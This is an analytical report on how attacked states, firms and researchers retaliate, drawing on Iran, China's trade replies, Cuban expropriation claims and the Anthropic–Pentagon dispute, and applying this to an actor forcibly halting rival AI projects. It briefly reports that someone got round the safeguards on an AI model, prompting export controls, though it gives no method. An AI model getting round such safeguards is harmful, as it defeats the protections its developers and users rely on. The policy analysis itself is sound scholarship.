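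Nobody outside Iran can say whether it is secretly enriching uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency cannot rule out that Iran has diverted material from peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News, and in September the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Iran still denies wanting a bomb. It has a plausible innocent reason to keep inspectors away, since its enemies could learn from their reports what had survived and where, but a government that was secretly enriching would give the same reason. Iraq misled outsiders after 1981 by showing inspectors the ruins of its bombed reactor, while Iran has kept inspectors just as uninformed by showing them nothing. The American and Israeli governments now know less about Iran's uranium than they did before they bombed the country.

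An actor that forcibly halted rival AI projects would have to assure its targets that it would not attack again, and Iran's terms for letting inspectors back show how difficult that could be. In a joint statement with China and Russia, Iran asked for an end to all threats and for "credible assurances" that the attacks would not recur. Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’* reproduces part of the statement. It is hard to see who could give such assurances, since the United States and Israel have attacked twice in nine months, the second time during negotiations. Al-Manar belongs to Hezbollah and is not a neutral source, but the demand is on record, and one would expect it from a state whose attackers have kept all their power.

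Some Iranians want to go further and leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the supreme leader, called for Iran to consider leaving, according to *Iran’s Assembly of Experts* (2026) from the state broadcaster Press TV. A day later, Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) covered the same argument in parliament. The MP Abolfazl Zohrevand told the Russian news agency TASS that the strikes and the killing of scientists had already "pushed" Iran out of the treaty (*Iran actually no longer NPT member after strikes on its nuclear facilities*).

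Members of parliament in Tehran have threatened to leave the treaty many times since the early 2000s, so their speeches alone mean little. The Assembly matters more, and the legal preparations are further along than before. Vesti Kavkaza's *Iran ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* quotes the head of parliament's security committee as saying that the bills are drafted and registered, and that parliament will pass them quickly once the state's leaders decide. Iran would then have to give three months' notice under the treaty. As of late November the leaders had not decided. They may find the threat more useful than withdrawal, because withdrawing could invite another attack and would embarrass China and Russia, which are defending Iran on the ground that it is still a member.

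### Overtness, deaths and means

| Attack | Loss | Response | Delay | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, discovered June 2010 | About 1,000 centrifuges | Denial-of-service attacks on American banks | About 18 months after discovery | Probable for the nuclear dispute, unproven for Stuxnet itself |
| Wiping of oil ministry computers, April 2012 | Data | Shamoon attack on Saudi Aramco | Four months | Plausible; sanctions are a rival explanation |
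| Killing of scientists, 2010–12 | Four dead, one wounded | Attacks on Israeli diplomats | 33 days after the last killing | Likely; Iran denied it, and Hezbollah had its own motive |
| Killing of Fakhrizadeh, November 2020 | One leading scientist | Law ordering 20% enrichment and fewer inspections | Four days to the law, 38 to enrichment | Strong for the timing, weaker for the policy |
| Sabotage at Natanz, April 2021 | Power supply and centrifuges | Enrichment to 60% | Two days to the announcement | Strong; the president said so |
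| Israeli campaign, June 2025 | Nuclear sites, commanders, scientists, about 1,000 dead | About 500 missiles at Israel | Hours | Certain |
| American strikes, June 2025 | Three nuclear sites | Missiles at Al Udeid after a warning | One day | Certain |
| Both campaigns of June 2025 | As above | End of inspections at the bombed sites | Days | Strong; later sanctions prolonged it |
| War from 28 February 2026 | The supreme leader, thousands of lives, more nuclear sites | Missiles across the Gulf, closure of Hormuz, strikes on datacentres | Hours to days | Certain for the war, weak for the nuclear programme |
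| American strike on Darkhovin, July 2026 | Unfinished power plant | Claimed missile strike on Amazon in Bahrain | Under two weeks | Iran stated the motive; nobody has confirmed the strike |

Iran answered every secret attack in the table with something deniable or with more enrichment, and it answered the open campaigns of 2025 and 2026 with missiles within about a day. Openness may help explain the difference, because a government needs time to find out who attacked it in secret, and it can delay a reply more easily if its own citizens are unsure what happened. But the open campaigns were also by far the largest attacks. On 26 October 2024 Israel openly bombed Iranian air defences and missile factories, doing far less damage than it did in 2025, and Iran did not fire missiles in reply at the time. This suggests that Iran does not fire missiles just because an attack is open, although that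 raid was itself an answer to an Iranian missile attack, so Iran may have been content to end the exchange there.

Deaths explain less about Iran's retaliation than the experiments on provocation would suggest. The sabotage of Natanz killed nobody, yet Iran responded with its biggest step towards bomb-grade uranium. Fakhrizadeh's death led to a smaller step. Deaths do seem to affect whether Iran tries to hurt people in return. It apparently targeted diplomats when someone was killing its scientists, and it fired at Israeli cities when Israel was killing Iranians in large numbers. After its centrifuges broke, it seems to have attacked websites. The evidence for this pattern is only suggestive, because there are few cases and the motive is disputed in two of them.

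In 2010 Iran lacked the means to answer Stuxnet in kind, but its most dramatic change of behaviour came later, when the threat it faced changed. In June 2025 it already had missiles that could reach every American base in the Gulf, and it fired a handful at one of them after giving notice. Eight months later it attacked them all, even though Israel had bombed its arsenal in the meantime. In 2025 Iran's rulers could expect to survive if they kept their reply small, but in 2026 their enemies had killed the supreme leader and were hoping for the regime to fall. In the inequality p × G > C, the extra harm from retaliating (C) had dropped sharply because the worst was already happening, as it had for Saddam in January 1991.

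Iran's mild replies came after attacks that left its government secure and most of the country untouched. An actor that shut down all of a state's advanced AI work, then watched the state's networks to keep it shut down, would look to that state's leaders more like the attackers of 2026 than those of 2025, and so would be less likely to get a mild reply.

Iran's conduct also offers partial evidence on whether it retaliates for revenge or deterrence. It has harmed many people who had no part in the attacks on it, which suggests revenge. Its denials in 2012 also suggest revenge, although Iran can't have expected anyone to believe its denial of the magnetic bomb on an Israeli car, and the bomb was still a clear threat. Its restraint at Al Udeid points towards deterrence, since a government bent on making Americans suffer would not have warned them to take cover. Iran's record doesn't show how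 it would treat an attacker that was no longer dangerous, because the United States and Israel have both remained dangerous to it.

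## Whether a great power would respond as weaker states did

Iraq, Syria and Iran were all much weaker than the states that bombed them. The United States and China, which have the most to lose from a forcible halt, have nuclear weapons and the world's two largest economies. Syria's reaction is a poor guide to theirs because of a *selection effect* in the historical record. Governments that attack a nuclear programme usually think they can withstand the retaliation, so most recorded responses come from countries that could not do the attacker much harm.

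### How the selection effect works

Suppose, with invented figures, that ten countries have programmes their rivals would like to destroy. Five are weak, and each has a 10 per cent chance of carrying out a serious reprisal if attacked. For the other five, which are strong, the chance is 70 per cent. If the rivals attack only the weak countries, serious reprisals will follow about 10 per cent of attacks. Using that figure to predict a strong country's response would underestimate the chance of a serious reprisal by a factor of seven.

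Real attackers are less careful than this. Some misjudge their victim, and others expect painful retaliation and attack anyway, as Trump apparently did over the Strait of Hormuz. These cases make the record less misleading, but they are few.

The same problem affects research on international crises in general. In *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis* (2024), Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues analysed 300 crises between 1963 and 2019 for a project supporting the American nuclear command. They note, following the political scientist James Fearon, that a state takes its rival's visible military strength into account before starting a crisis. Strength may therefore look useless in a sample of crises because the sample omits the crises it prevented.

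One of their results casts some doubt on the forecast that retaliation depends on the method. States were more likely to respond in kind, whether to violence or to restraint, when the stakes were low. For a great power that thought its future depended on AI, the stakes would be about as high as possible, so an actor that wiped its servers without bloodshed would have less reason to expect an equally mild reply.

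Iran shows how the selection works within a single country. Israeli and American officials had talked about bombing its nuclear plants for many years before doing so. Brewer (2026) explains in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* that Iran had relied on allied militias and a large missile force to threaten its enemies with unacceptable pain. Its ability to build a bomb quickly also seems to have discouraged a stronger American response to attacks by the militias, at least until about April 2024. During the rest of that year, Iran's other forces weakened and their limits became obvious. Its leaders came to see the nuclear programme as a vulnerability, and the attack followed in June 2025. Iran had by then lost much of its power to deter, so its reply is a poor guide even to what it would have done a few years earlier.

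### What Fuhrmann and Kreps found

The main statistical study of the subject partly contradicts this account. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) collected all the cases they could find between 1941 and 2000 where a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. A count through 2007 includes only 16 attacks, most of them during wars that had started for other reasons. In *Military Strikes against Iran’s Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) could name only two peacetime strikes, the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria.

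*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* found that a state was more likely to attack another country's nuclear programme, or to consider it, if the two had already fought, if the other country was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policies were very different. The result for earlier fighting was the clearest. FORRT's online atlas of replications records that other researchers reran the original code on the original data in 2020 and got the same figure. This rules out an arithmetic error but does not test the result on new cases.

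Fuhrmann and Kreps found no sign that the prospect of military retaliation deterred attackers, and concluded that a state will accept serious consequences if it feels threatened enough. If they are right, attackers do not choose targets based on how strongly those targets could retaliate, so the selection effect would be small.

The study covers only targets without nuclear weapons, so it cannot show whether the fear of nuclear retaliation deters anyone. It also includes so few attacks that a moderate effect could easily go undetected. The countries that most frighten their rivals also tend to have strong armed forces, which makes it hard to separate the fear that provokes an attack from the strength that discourages one. Fuhrmann himself writes in a later survey, *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, that the United States did not attack China and North Korea partly because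 the consequences of attacking them would have been too serious. He adds in a note that many such considerations had no statistically significant effect.

The political scientists Monteiro and Debs argue in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* that a weak state without a powerful ally never gets the opportunity to build a nuclear weapon because its enemies can stop it, while a strong state can deter a preventive attack as it builds. If they are right, strong states are missing from the list of bombed countries because their strength protected them. Cross-national research described by the Rising Powers Initiative fits this view. A country's risk of being attacked rises as it gets closer to a nuclear weapon and drops sharply once it has one, although not below the risk for countries that never tried to build one.

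The bias is probably real, but Fuhrmann and Kreps show that it has a limit, because a government that is frightened enough will attack a target that can hurt it badly. People who believe that a rival's AI may kill everyone are about as frightened as a government can be, so a forcible halt could be the first case in which the victims include great powers.

The sample is also biased in a way that may exaggerate retaliation. Attackers mostly strike countries they have already fought, so nearly all the victims had old grievances against them. A worldwide halt would also close laboratories in countries that had been on good terms with the halting actor, and these would start with less hatred to act on. Fuhrmann points out that every non-nuclear country attacked was undemocratic, so the strikes provide no direct evidence of how an elected government behaves after a foreign power destroys something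 it values as much as a nuclear programme.

### Strikes that governments weighed and rejected

Attacks that a government planned and then called off show how it expected a stronger victim to respond, but not whether that expectation was correct.

President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb. According to Fuhrmann, his officials considered sending Taiwanese saboteurs to the mainland and even using tactical nuclear weapons against the Chinese plants. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would help or at least stand aside, but Khrushchev was not interested. A State Department study the following spring concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the military risks and political damage of an attack. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers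 decided against an unprovoked strike, partly because they feared China's response and partly because they doubted that the bomb was worth a war. China tested its first bomb a month later.

After Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969, Boris Davydov, a Soviet diplomat in Washington, asked a State Department official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear sites. Historians still disagree about whether the Soviet Union was planning an attack or bluffing. China by then had a few nuclear weapons and a very large army, and an attack could have led to a long land war.

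China's response to this threat is one of the few pieces of evidence about how a large power behaves when it fears a disarming strike. China moved its leaders out of Beijing, agreed to talks on the border, and began to improve relations with the United States. President Nixon visited Beijing in February 1972. None of this was retaliation as defined here, because no strike took place and China did not set out to punish anyone. But Moscow ended up with its two main rivals cooperating against it. A halted great power could likewise do the halting actor's home country a great deal of damage by aligning with that country's rivals.

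A state's wealth matters less to a decision about attacking it than its ability to hurt something the attacker cares about. In 1994 the United States prepared to bomb North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. William Perry, then the defence secretary, later said that he and his colleagues had been willing to risk a war. North Korea was poor and had few allies, but its artillery could reach Seoul. American commanders expected a war to kill or wound about 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops in its first three months. In October the two governments instead signed an agreement that froze the reactor for eight years.

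India came closer to acting. Fuhrmann recounts that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s but cancelled it at the last minute. Pakistani officials had considered attacking Indian nuclear plants in return. In December 1988 the two countries signed an agreement, still in force, not to attack each other's nuclear installations. The agreement was useful to both because each could hit the other's plants.

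Governments sometimes hold back for reasons other than fear of the victim. When Israel asked George W. Bush to bomb Syria's reactor in 2007, he judged that it would be militarily easy but that an unannounced attack on a sovereign country would bring "severe blowback". Israel then bombed the reactor itself. Libya, by contrast, wanted revenge but lacked the means. After Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, Libya wanted to bomb Israel's reactor at Dimona and sought help from Iraq and the Soviet Union, but neither showed much interest. With long-range bombers, Libya might have retaliated, making the Osirak raid a very different precedent.

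No nuclear-armed state has yet lost a major weapons programme to an attack, but some have suffered limited strikes. On 26 February 2019 Indian aircraft bombed what India called a terrorist camp near Balakot in Pakistan. The next day Pakistani aircraft dropped bombs on open ground near Indian military positions and shot down an Indian fighter. Pakistan returned the captured pilot two days later. This quick, restrained response resembles Iran's missile attack on Al Udeid. Unlike Iraq in 1981, Pakistan could strike back at once without risking its existence.

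### Chip controls and the Chinese reply

The closest evidence on how China would respond comes from trade restrictions. On 7 October 2022 the United States banned the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines needed to make them. It also barred Americans from helping Chinese factories produce such chips. The United States was openly trying to hold back the AI of a nuclear-armed state, though the controls killed no one, destroyed no property, and slowed Chinese AI work without ending it.

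At first China did little. In December 2022 it complained to the World Trade Organization. In May 2023 it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, an American maker of memory chips. On 3 July, three days after the Netherlands published its own limits on exports of chipmaking machines, China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need a licence. Chipmakers and weapons manufacturers use both metals, and China dominates the supply. Its exports of both fell to zero in August, then partly recovered as officials began to grant licences.

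China's later replies were faster and harsher. The United States tightened its chip controls on 2 December 2024, and the next day China banned the export of gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare-earth metals and the magnets made from them. Its magnet exports in May were about three quarters lower than a year earlier, and several car factories abroad had to stop work. On 9 October, ten days after Washington extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of the listed companies, China announced rules that would have covered even foreign-made goods containing traces of its rare earths. Within a day, Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff.

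Each of these rounds ended in a bargain. In June 2025 China agreed to speed up its export licence approvals, and the United States lifted recent restrictions on chip-design software. On 30 October Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea, and each side suspended its newest measures for a year. China soon also suspended its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. China's licensing requirements from April 2025 and the core of the American chip controls stayed in place.

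China's response looks far more like bargaining than revenge. China chose measures it could relax one shipment at a time, and it relaxed them when it got something in return. The ban of December 2024 was probably also meant as punishment, since it singled out American buyers and came within a day of the chip controls that provoked it. But China gave up the ban after eleven months, while most of those controls were still in force, which a government set on making the United States suffer would not have done.

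Two features of the dispute make it an uncertain guide to the aftermath of a halt. First, the United States always had more controls it could impose or lift, so China had a reason both to deter it and to make deals with it. After a handover, the halting actor may have nothing left to trade. A halted state that still wanted to hurt it would be acting from a different motive, which these episodes barely test. Second, China's replies grew stronger over time. Its response in 2022 was mild, but it had not yet worked out what it could do. From 2023 onwards it learned how much foreign industry depended on its metals, and it used that power more freely each time.

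China put much more money into replacing what it had lost than into punishing anyone. In May 2024 it set up a third state fund for the chip industry, worth about $47 billion. Lawsuits by restricted firms played only a small part in its response. When Washington let Nvidia resume sales of a weakened AI chip in the summer of 2025, Chinese officials discouraged their own firms from buying it. If a halting actor tried to settle matters by returning the chips, its rivals might no longer want to depend on them.

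### Nexperia

China responded more quickly to an actual seizure. Nexperia, which makes simple, cheap chips used in almost every car, is based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen but belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to gain the power to block the company's decisions, saying it feared that the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving technology and production out of Europe. An Amsterdam court suspended him the next day and soon afterwards put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under a trustee's control.

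The Dutch government had taken control of Nexperia, but China could still block most of the company's sales. On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's factory in Dongguan, which packages about 70 per cent of its chips. Within weeks Honda had stopped production at a plant in Mexico and other carmakers were warning that they would run out of chips. China began to exempt civilian orders in early November, after Trump and Xi met, and on 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order on Nexperia.

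The settlement left the court's measures in place, and in February 2026 the court ordered a formal investigation of the company and kept Zhang suspended. Headquarters had stopped sending silicon wafers to Dongguan the previous October, and the Dutch and Chinese halves of the company continued to dispute supplies and control.

China clearly demanded the return of control, and it eased the ban as it got part of what it wanted. The episode fits the forecast of limited retaliation motivated mainly by recovery. Retaliation used for bargaining can still harm bystanders as much as revenge does while it lasts, and the ban hurt people who had no part in the decision, such as Honda's workers in Mexico.

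### Whether an attacked superpower would back down

Writers on AI strategy have asked what a superpower would do if a rival sabotaged its AI programme. Most of the debate is about MAIM, the standoff Hendrycks and colleagues describe, in which rivals threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published an early critique, and Mazarr repeats its main points in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also worry about attacks based on poor intelligence, especially because no obvious threshold would show when the other side's progress justified starting a war. They add that a side that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked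 could prevent the attack. They fear that both sides would watch each other with something close to paranoia, in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

The difference in targets also helps explain the selection effect. Israel could stop the Iraqi and Syrian reactors by destroying one building in each country. Halting AI projects in the United States or China would take a campaign of attacks, which would give the target country more time to respond and look much more like the start of a general war.

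Mazarr goes further in his later essay and argues that preventive attacks are unlikely in any case. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single moment would leave a rival facing sudden defeat. He also reads the evidence on Chinese officials as showing that they see the contest as gradual, though he admits that perceptions could change if a sharp threshold appeared. Hendrycks and colleagues instead expect self-improving AI systems to turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. The likelihood of a forcible halt depends largely on who is right about the speed of progress.

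Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts rough numbers on the disagreement. He is a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence. He divides the MAIM argument into three claims:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent likely);
- if so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60 per cent);
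- if that happens too, the United States will back down and not risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

Multiplying these gives a chance of about 25 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) for the whole sequence. The same figures imply a chance of about 17 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. Delaney presents the numbers as personal judgements. He also notes that the third claim affects the second, because China would be less willing to attack if it expected a fierce American response.

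He expects the United States to give way because Americans care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about winning a race to superintelligence, and because China would probably offer to limit its own AI in return. Washington could also say it was slowing down because of its own safety concerns, which would spare it some humiliation, much as silence did for Assad. But hawks might prevail because giving way would look weak, or the government might move its computing underground and carry on.

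Delaney uses "backing down" to mean giving up the race, which does not rule out retaliation. The United States could accept a joint slowdown and still sanction the Chinese officials who ordered the sabotage, or it could keep racing without punishing anyone. His 60 per cent is closer to an estimate of whether the halt would hold than of whether the United States would retaliate.

Some of the advice in this debate would make later retaliation more likely. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, but also wants the United States to keep a guaranteed ability to retaliate, so that no attacker could expect to go unpunished. Delaney suggests that people who would rather the United States keep racing than submit should favour a public commitment to severe retaliation. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic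 Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. These measures might prevent an attack. But if a halt happened anyway, its victims would have more surviving forces to retaliate with, and a president who had sworn to punish any attack would find it harder not to respond.

These writers all discuss the crisis itself, when the attacker still has its weapons and the race may still be on. Their estimates do not apply to the years after a handover. Fear of a world war might make Washington back down during the crisis, but that fear would be weaker once the halting actor had disbanded its forces. The wish to win the race would also be weaker once the race had stopped. The injury would remain, along with whatever means of retaliation the halted state still had.

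### What a great power would still have after the handover

A great power would almost certainly still have its nuclear weapons, because destroying datacentres does not disable missiles. Delaney thinks that even an early superintelligence would struggle to neutralise a large arsenal, and that perhaps dozens of warheads would survive the attempt. A government would be very unlikely to use these weapons to avenge lost chips years later. But they would protect it while it did smaller things, such as sabotaging companies or abducting engineers, because nobody could invade it in response. They therefore lower C in the inequality p × G > C. They would be less useful for extorting an apology or compensation. Fuhrmann cites research on more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001, which found that nuclear-armed states were no more likely than others to get what they demanded.

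Cyber forces would also survive, since they depend more on skilled people and access to foreign networks than on the largest AI systems. In February 2024, American agencies reported that hackers working for the Chinese government had maintained access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. China denies this. Such access, if it exists, could outlast a halt and the handover after it unless the halting actor had searched for it. Cyber forces are also better suited than missiles to a quiet reprisal against a company or a retired official.

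Whether states could retaliate by withholding supplies would depend on what the halting actor had destroyed. The United States and its allies design the best chips and build the machines that make them, while China refines most of the metals. If the actor wrecked datacentres but left the mines and factories alone, every country that wanted to replace its computers for ordinary purposes would have to buy from the states that owned those mines and factories, and those states could refuse to sell to the actor's home country. Destroying the chip factories too would remove this means of retaliation, but it would injure far more people and make the halt much harder to forgive.

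Trained people are the hardest of these assets to remove. In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps doubted that bombing Iran would work, partly because Iran had the people to rebuild its plants fairly quickly. A government that kept a few hundred of its best AI researchers together in one institute, paid them and gave them some permitted work could restart its programme within months of getting enough chips.

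## What firms and researchers do when their work is seized, destroyed or banned

A halted company can sue, lobby its government or write off the loss, but it can't fire missiles or withhold rare metals as a state might. Researchers usually have less money and influence than their employers, but they can take their skills elsewhere. There are good records of what companies do when a government takes their property. The evidence on researchers is more limited, and the best-known cases come from countries that had just lost a war.

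### American claims against Cuba

In 1960, Fidel Castro's government seized American businesses and homes across Cuba and paid their owners nothing. The United States imposed an embargo, and Congress told the Foreign Claims Settlement Commission, a federal agency that values such losses, to gather the evidence while it was fresh and certify what each owner had lost. The Justice Department's *Completed Programs* lists 8,821 claims, of which the commission certified 5,913, worth $1.9 billion. The fund for paying them is empty because the two governments have never reached a settlement.

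Individuals hold 5,013 of the certified claims and companies hold 900, according to PobleteTamargo's *US Cuba Certified Claims Background and Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide from a law firm that represents claimants. But the U.S.-Cuba Trade and Economic Council, a business group, calculates that thirty large companies hold about 57 per cent of the value. The commission allows simple interest of 6 per cent a year, so a dollar lost in 1960 had grown to about five dollars by 2026, and the total value of the claims had grown to more than $9 billion.

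For decades the owners could do almost nothing with their certificates. Then, in February 1996, Cuban fighter jets shot down two unarmed American planes, and Congress responded by passing the Helms-Burton Act. Title III of the act lets Americans sue anyone who knowingly uses or profits from their confiscated property, and it triples the damages for certified claims. The owners thus gained a right to sue over the 1960 seizures because of public anger about an unrelated event 36 years later. The act let presidents suspend that right, and they did so continuously until the Trump administration ended the suspension on 2 May 2019.

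Exxon sued two Cuban state companies the same day. Castro's government had taken Exxon's oil refinery and more than a hundred of its service stations, and in 1969 the commission had valued the loss at about $72 million. Interest raises that to roughly $350 million, and trebling takes it above $1 billion. In June the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Exxon Mobil Corp. v. Corporación CIMEX, S. A. (Cuba)* (2026) that the Cuban companies cannot claim the immunity from lawsuits that foreign states usually have. Exxon may still never collect. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Says Helms-Burton Abrogates Foreign Sovereign Immunity* explains that American courts can normally seize a foreign state's property only if it has some connection with the United States, and the embargo prevents almost all such connections.

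Exxon had the same grievance in 1990 as in 2019, but it sued in 2019, when the law allowed it to. Similarly, the fictional ministry retaliated once doing so had become easier.

The defendants in the year's other ruling had not seized anything. An American company, Havana Docks, had built piers in Havana's harbour under a concession that was due to expire in 2004. Between 2016 and 2019, after the Obama administration had removed the barriers to cruises, four cruise lines landed nearly a million passengers there. Havana Docks sued them, and a trial court ordered each to pay about $110 million. In May the U.S. Supreme Court held, by eight votes to one, in *Havana Docks Corp. v. Royal Caribbean Cruises, Ltd* (2026) that the company could sue even though its concession would have expired before the first ship arrived. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Permits Claims Against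 Cruise Lines for Using Cuban Docks*, the four awards total twelve times the company's actual loss. The post also reports Justice Sonia Sotomayor's concern that the company might be able to sue the passengers too. A lower court must still decide whether the cruises count as lawful travel. If they do, Havana Docks would get nothing.

Most lawsuits under Title III have been against private parties, according to Steptoe's *ExxonMobil Prevails Before the Supreme Court in Landmark Helms-Burton Decision*. Private parties are easier to collect from than Cuba. If an actor that halted AI projects seized its rivals' chips and passed them to others at the handover, the new users could face similar claims, whereas melted chips would have no new users.

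However, Title III generally excludes property worth less than $50,000 when it was seized, which leaves only 913 of the certified claims, according to the U.S.-Cuba Trade and Economic Council's *There Are 5,913 Certified Claims*. The Council's *Five (.08%) Of 5,913 Certified Claimants* reports that only five certified claimants had sued by July 2020. For most of the others, a lawsuit would presumably cost more than they could expect to recover, so they keep their certificates and wait for a settlement.

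### How a claim outlives its owners

Most of the people who ran American businesses in Havana in 1960 are dead, but their claims survive, partly because the commission recorded them. Each certificate lists the owner, the property and its value, so nobody needs to find a witness. Under Title III, the certificate is also conclusive proof that the holder owns the claim.

People can also inherit claims, and PobleteTamargo's *International Claims Law* says that many Americans may have inherited one against Cuba or Russia without knowing it. When one company buys another, it acquires the other's claims too. The largest certified claim against Cuba, for about $268 million, originally belonged to an electricity company and, after a series of mergers, now belongs to the office supplies retailer Office Depot.

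A company can sell its claim to an investor who lost nothing. The Helms-Burton Act limits such sales by letting people sue over older Cuban seizures only if they acquired the claim before 12 March 1996, when the act became law. An AI company whose work was halted would face no such limit unless a new law created one.

A company can keep a claim alive for sixty years without anyone there feeling resentment. Office Depot's managers have no memories of Havana's power stations, but they would have to justify to shareholders any decision to give up a claim that might be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Corporate claims are therefore a poor measure of resentment.

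### The tribunal in The Hague

Iran's new government also took over American businesses after the 1979 revolution, and it broke its contracts with many others. The United States had leverage in this dispute because President Carter froze about $12 billion of Iranian assets after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran that November. Under the Algiers Accords of January 1981, Iran freed its 52 American hostages. In return, the United States released much of the money and ended the lawsuits against Iran in American courts.

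The companies had to take their claims to a new court in The Hague, the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal. Each government appointed three of its nine judges, and the other three came from neutral countries. Iran put $1 billion of the released money into an account for paying awards and promised to top it up whenever it fell below $500 million. Americans filed nearly 4,000 claims by the January 1982 deadline. The tribunal decided most of the larger claims one by one, and in 1990 the two governments settled the small ones with a lump sum. In such settlements, the foreign country pays the American government, which gives up its citizens' claims in return (Congressional Research Service, *The Foreign Claims Settlement Commission of the United States*, 2019).

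Iran eventually paid American claimants more than $2.5 billion. By the early 2000s the tribunal had dealt with nearly all their cases, leaving disputes between the two governments. The companies had no more reason to pursue Iran, even though the governments remained bitter enemies.

Some companies had to be forced to take part in the settlement. Iran owed Dames & Moore, an American engineering firm, more than $3 million for studying the site of a proposed nuclear power plant. The firm challenged the president's right to end its lawsuit and lost in the Supreme Court in 1981. A settlement like this needs both a government that can bind its citizens and a pool of money that the wrongdoer cannot easily withdraw. If an actor that halted rival AI projects dissolved itself without setting money aside, its victims would be in the same position as the Cuban claimants, with a recorded debt and nobody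 to pay it.

The accords did much less for the hostages, whom they barred from suing Iran. Former hostages spent decades asking courts and Congress for a way around that bar. In 2015 Congress promised them $10,000 for each day in captivity, up to $4.4 million each, from a fund that relied heavily on a French bank's fine for breaking American sanctions. A researcher detained or threatened by a halting actor would have more in common with the hostages than with Dames & Moore.

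### Anthropic against the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on ruling out domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In March Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The label shuts a supplier out of defence contracts, and the government had never publicly applied it to an American company before. Anthropic's executives said the designation could cost the company billions of dollars, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026).

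Anthropic filed two lawsuits that month, one against each designation. It argued that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety and had given it no chance to dispute the decision. The government replied that it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term and that the company's restrictions might disable military systems during operations.

Within hours, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, reports that they signed in a personal capacity. Nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI had signed an open letter urging their own employers to refuse the same two uses. OpenAI had signed its own contract with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. If a forced halt spared one company,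 its managers might likewise welcome the business while some of its researchers supported the companies that were halted.

So far the courts have disagreed. Judge Rita Lin in California blocked one designation on 26 March. In August she made the block permanent, ruling that the designation was unlawful and an unconstitutional attempt to punish Anthropic for speaking publicly. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation two to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a weapon system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had passed the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation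 Upheld* (2026) notes that the government needed to win only once, because contractors that depend on Anthropic's models still face legal risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive. Foretek (2026) reports in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* that former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. On 18 November, the government asked the court to refuse it.

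In June a different restriction brought Anthropic closer to a halt. Someone had found a way round the safeguards on its model Fable, and the Commerce Department put export controls on Fable and the more powerful Mythos. Kahn (2026), in *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government*, reports that the company had to disable Mythos for all users for two weeks. This time it negotiated. It sent technical staff to Washington, strengthened Fable's safeguards and let executives other than its chief, Dario Amodei, lead the talks. It had already hired a lobbying firm well connected to Trump's circle. The government lifted the last of the controls on 30 June. A lawsuit might have succeeded too, but it could have kept Mythos offline for much longer, since the first final ruling on the Pentagon's designations took more than five months.

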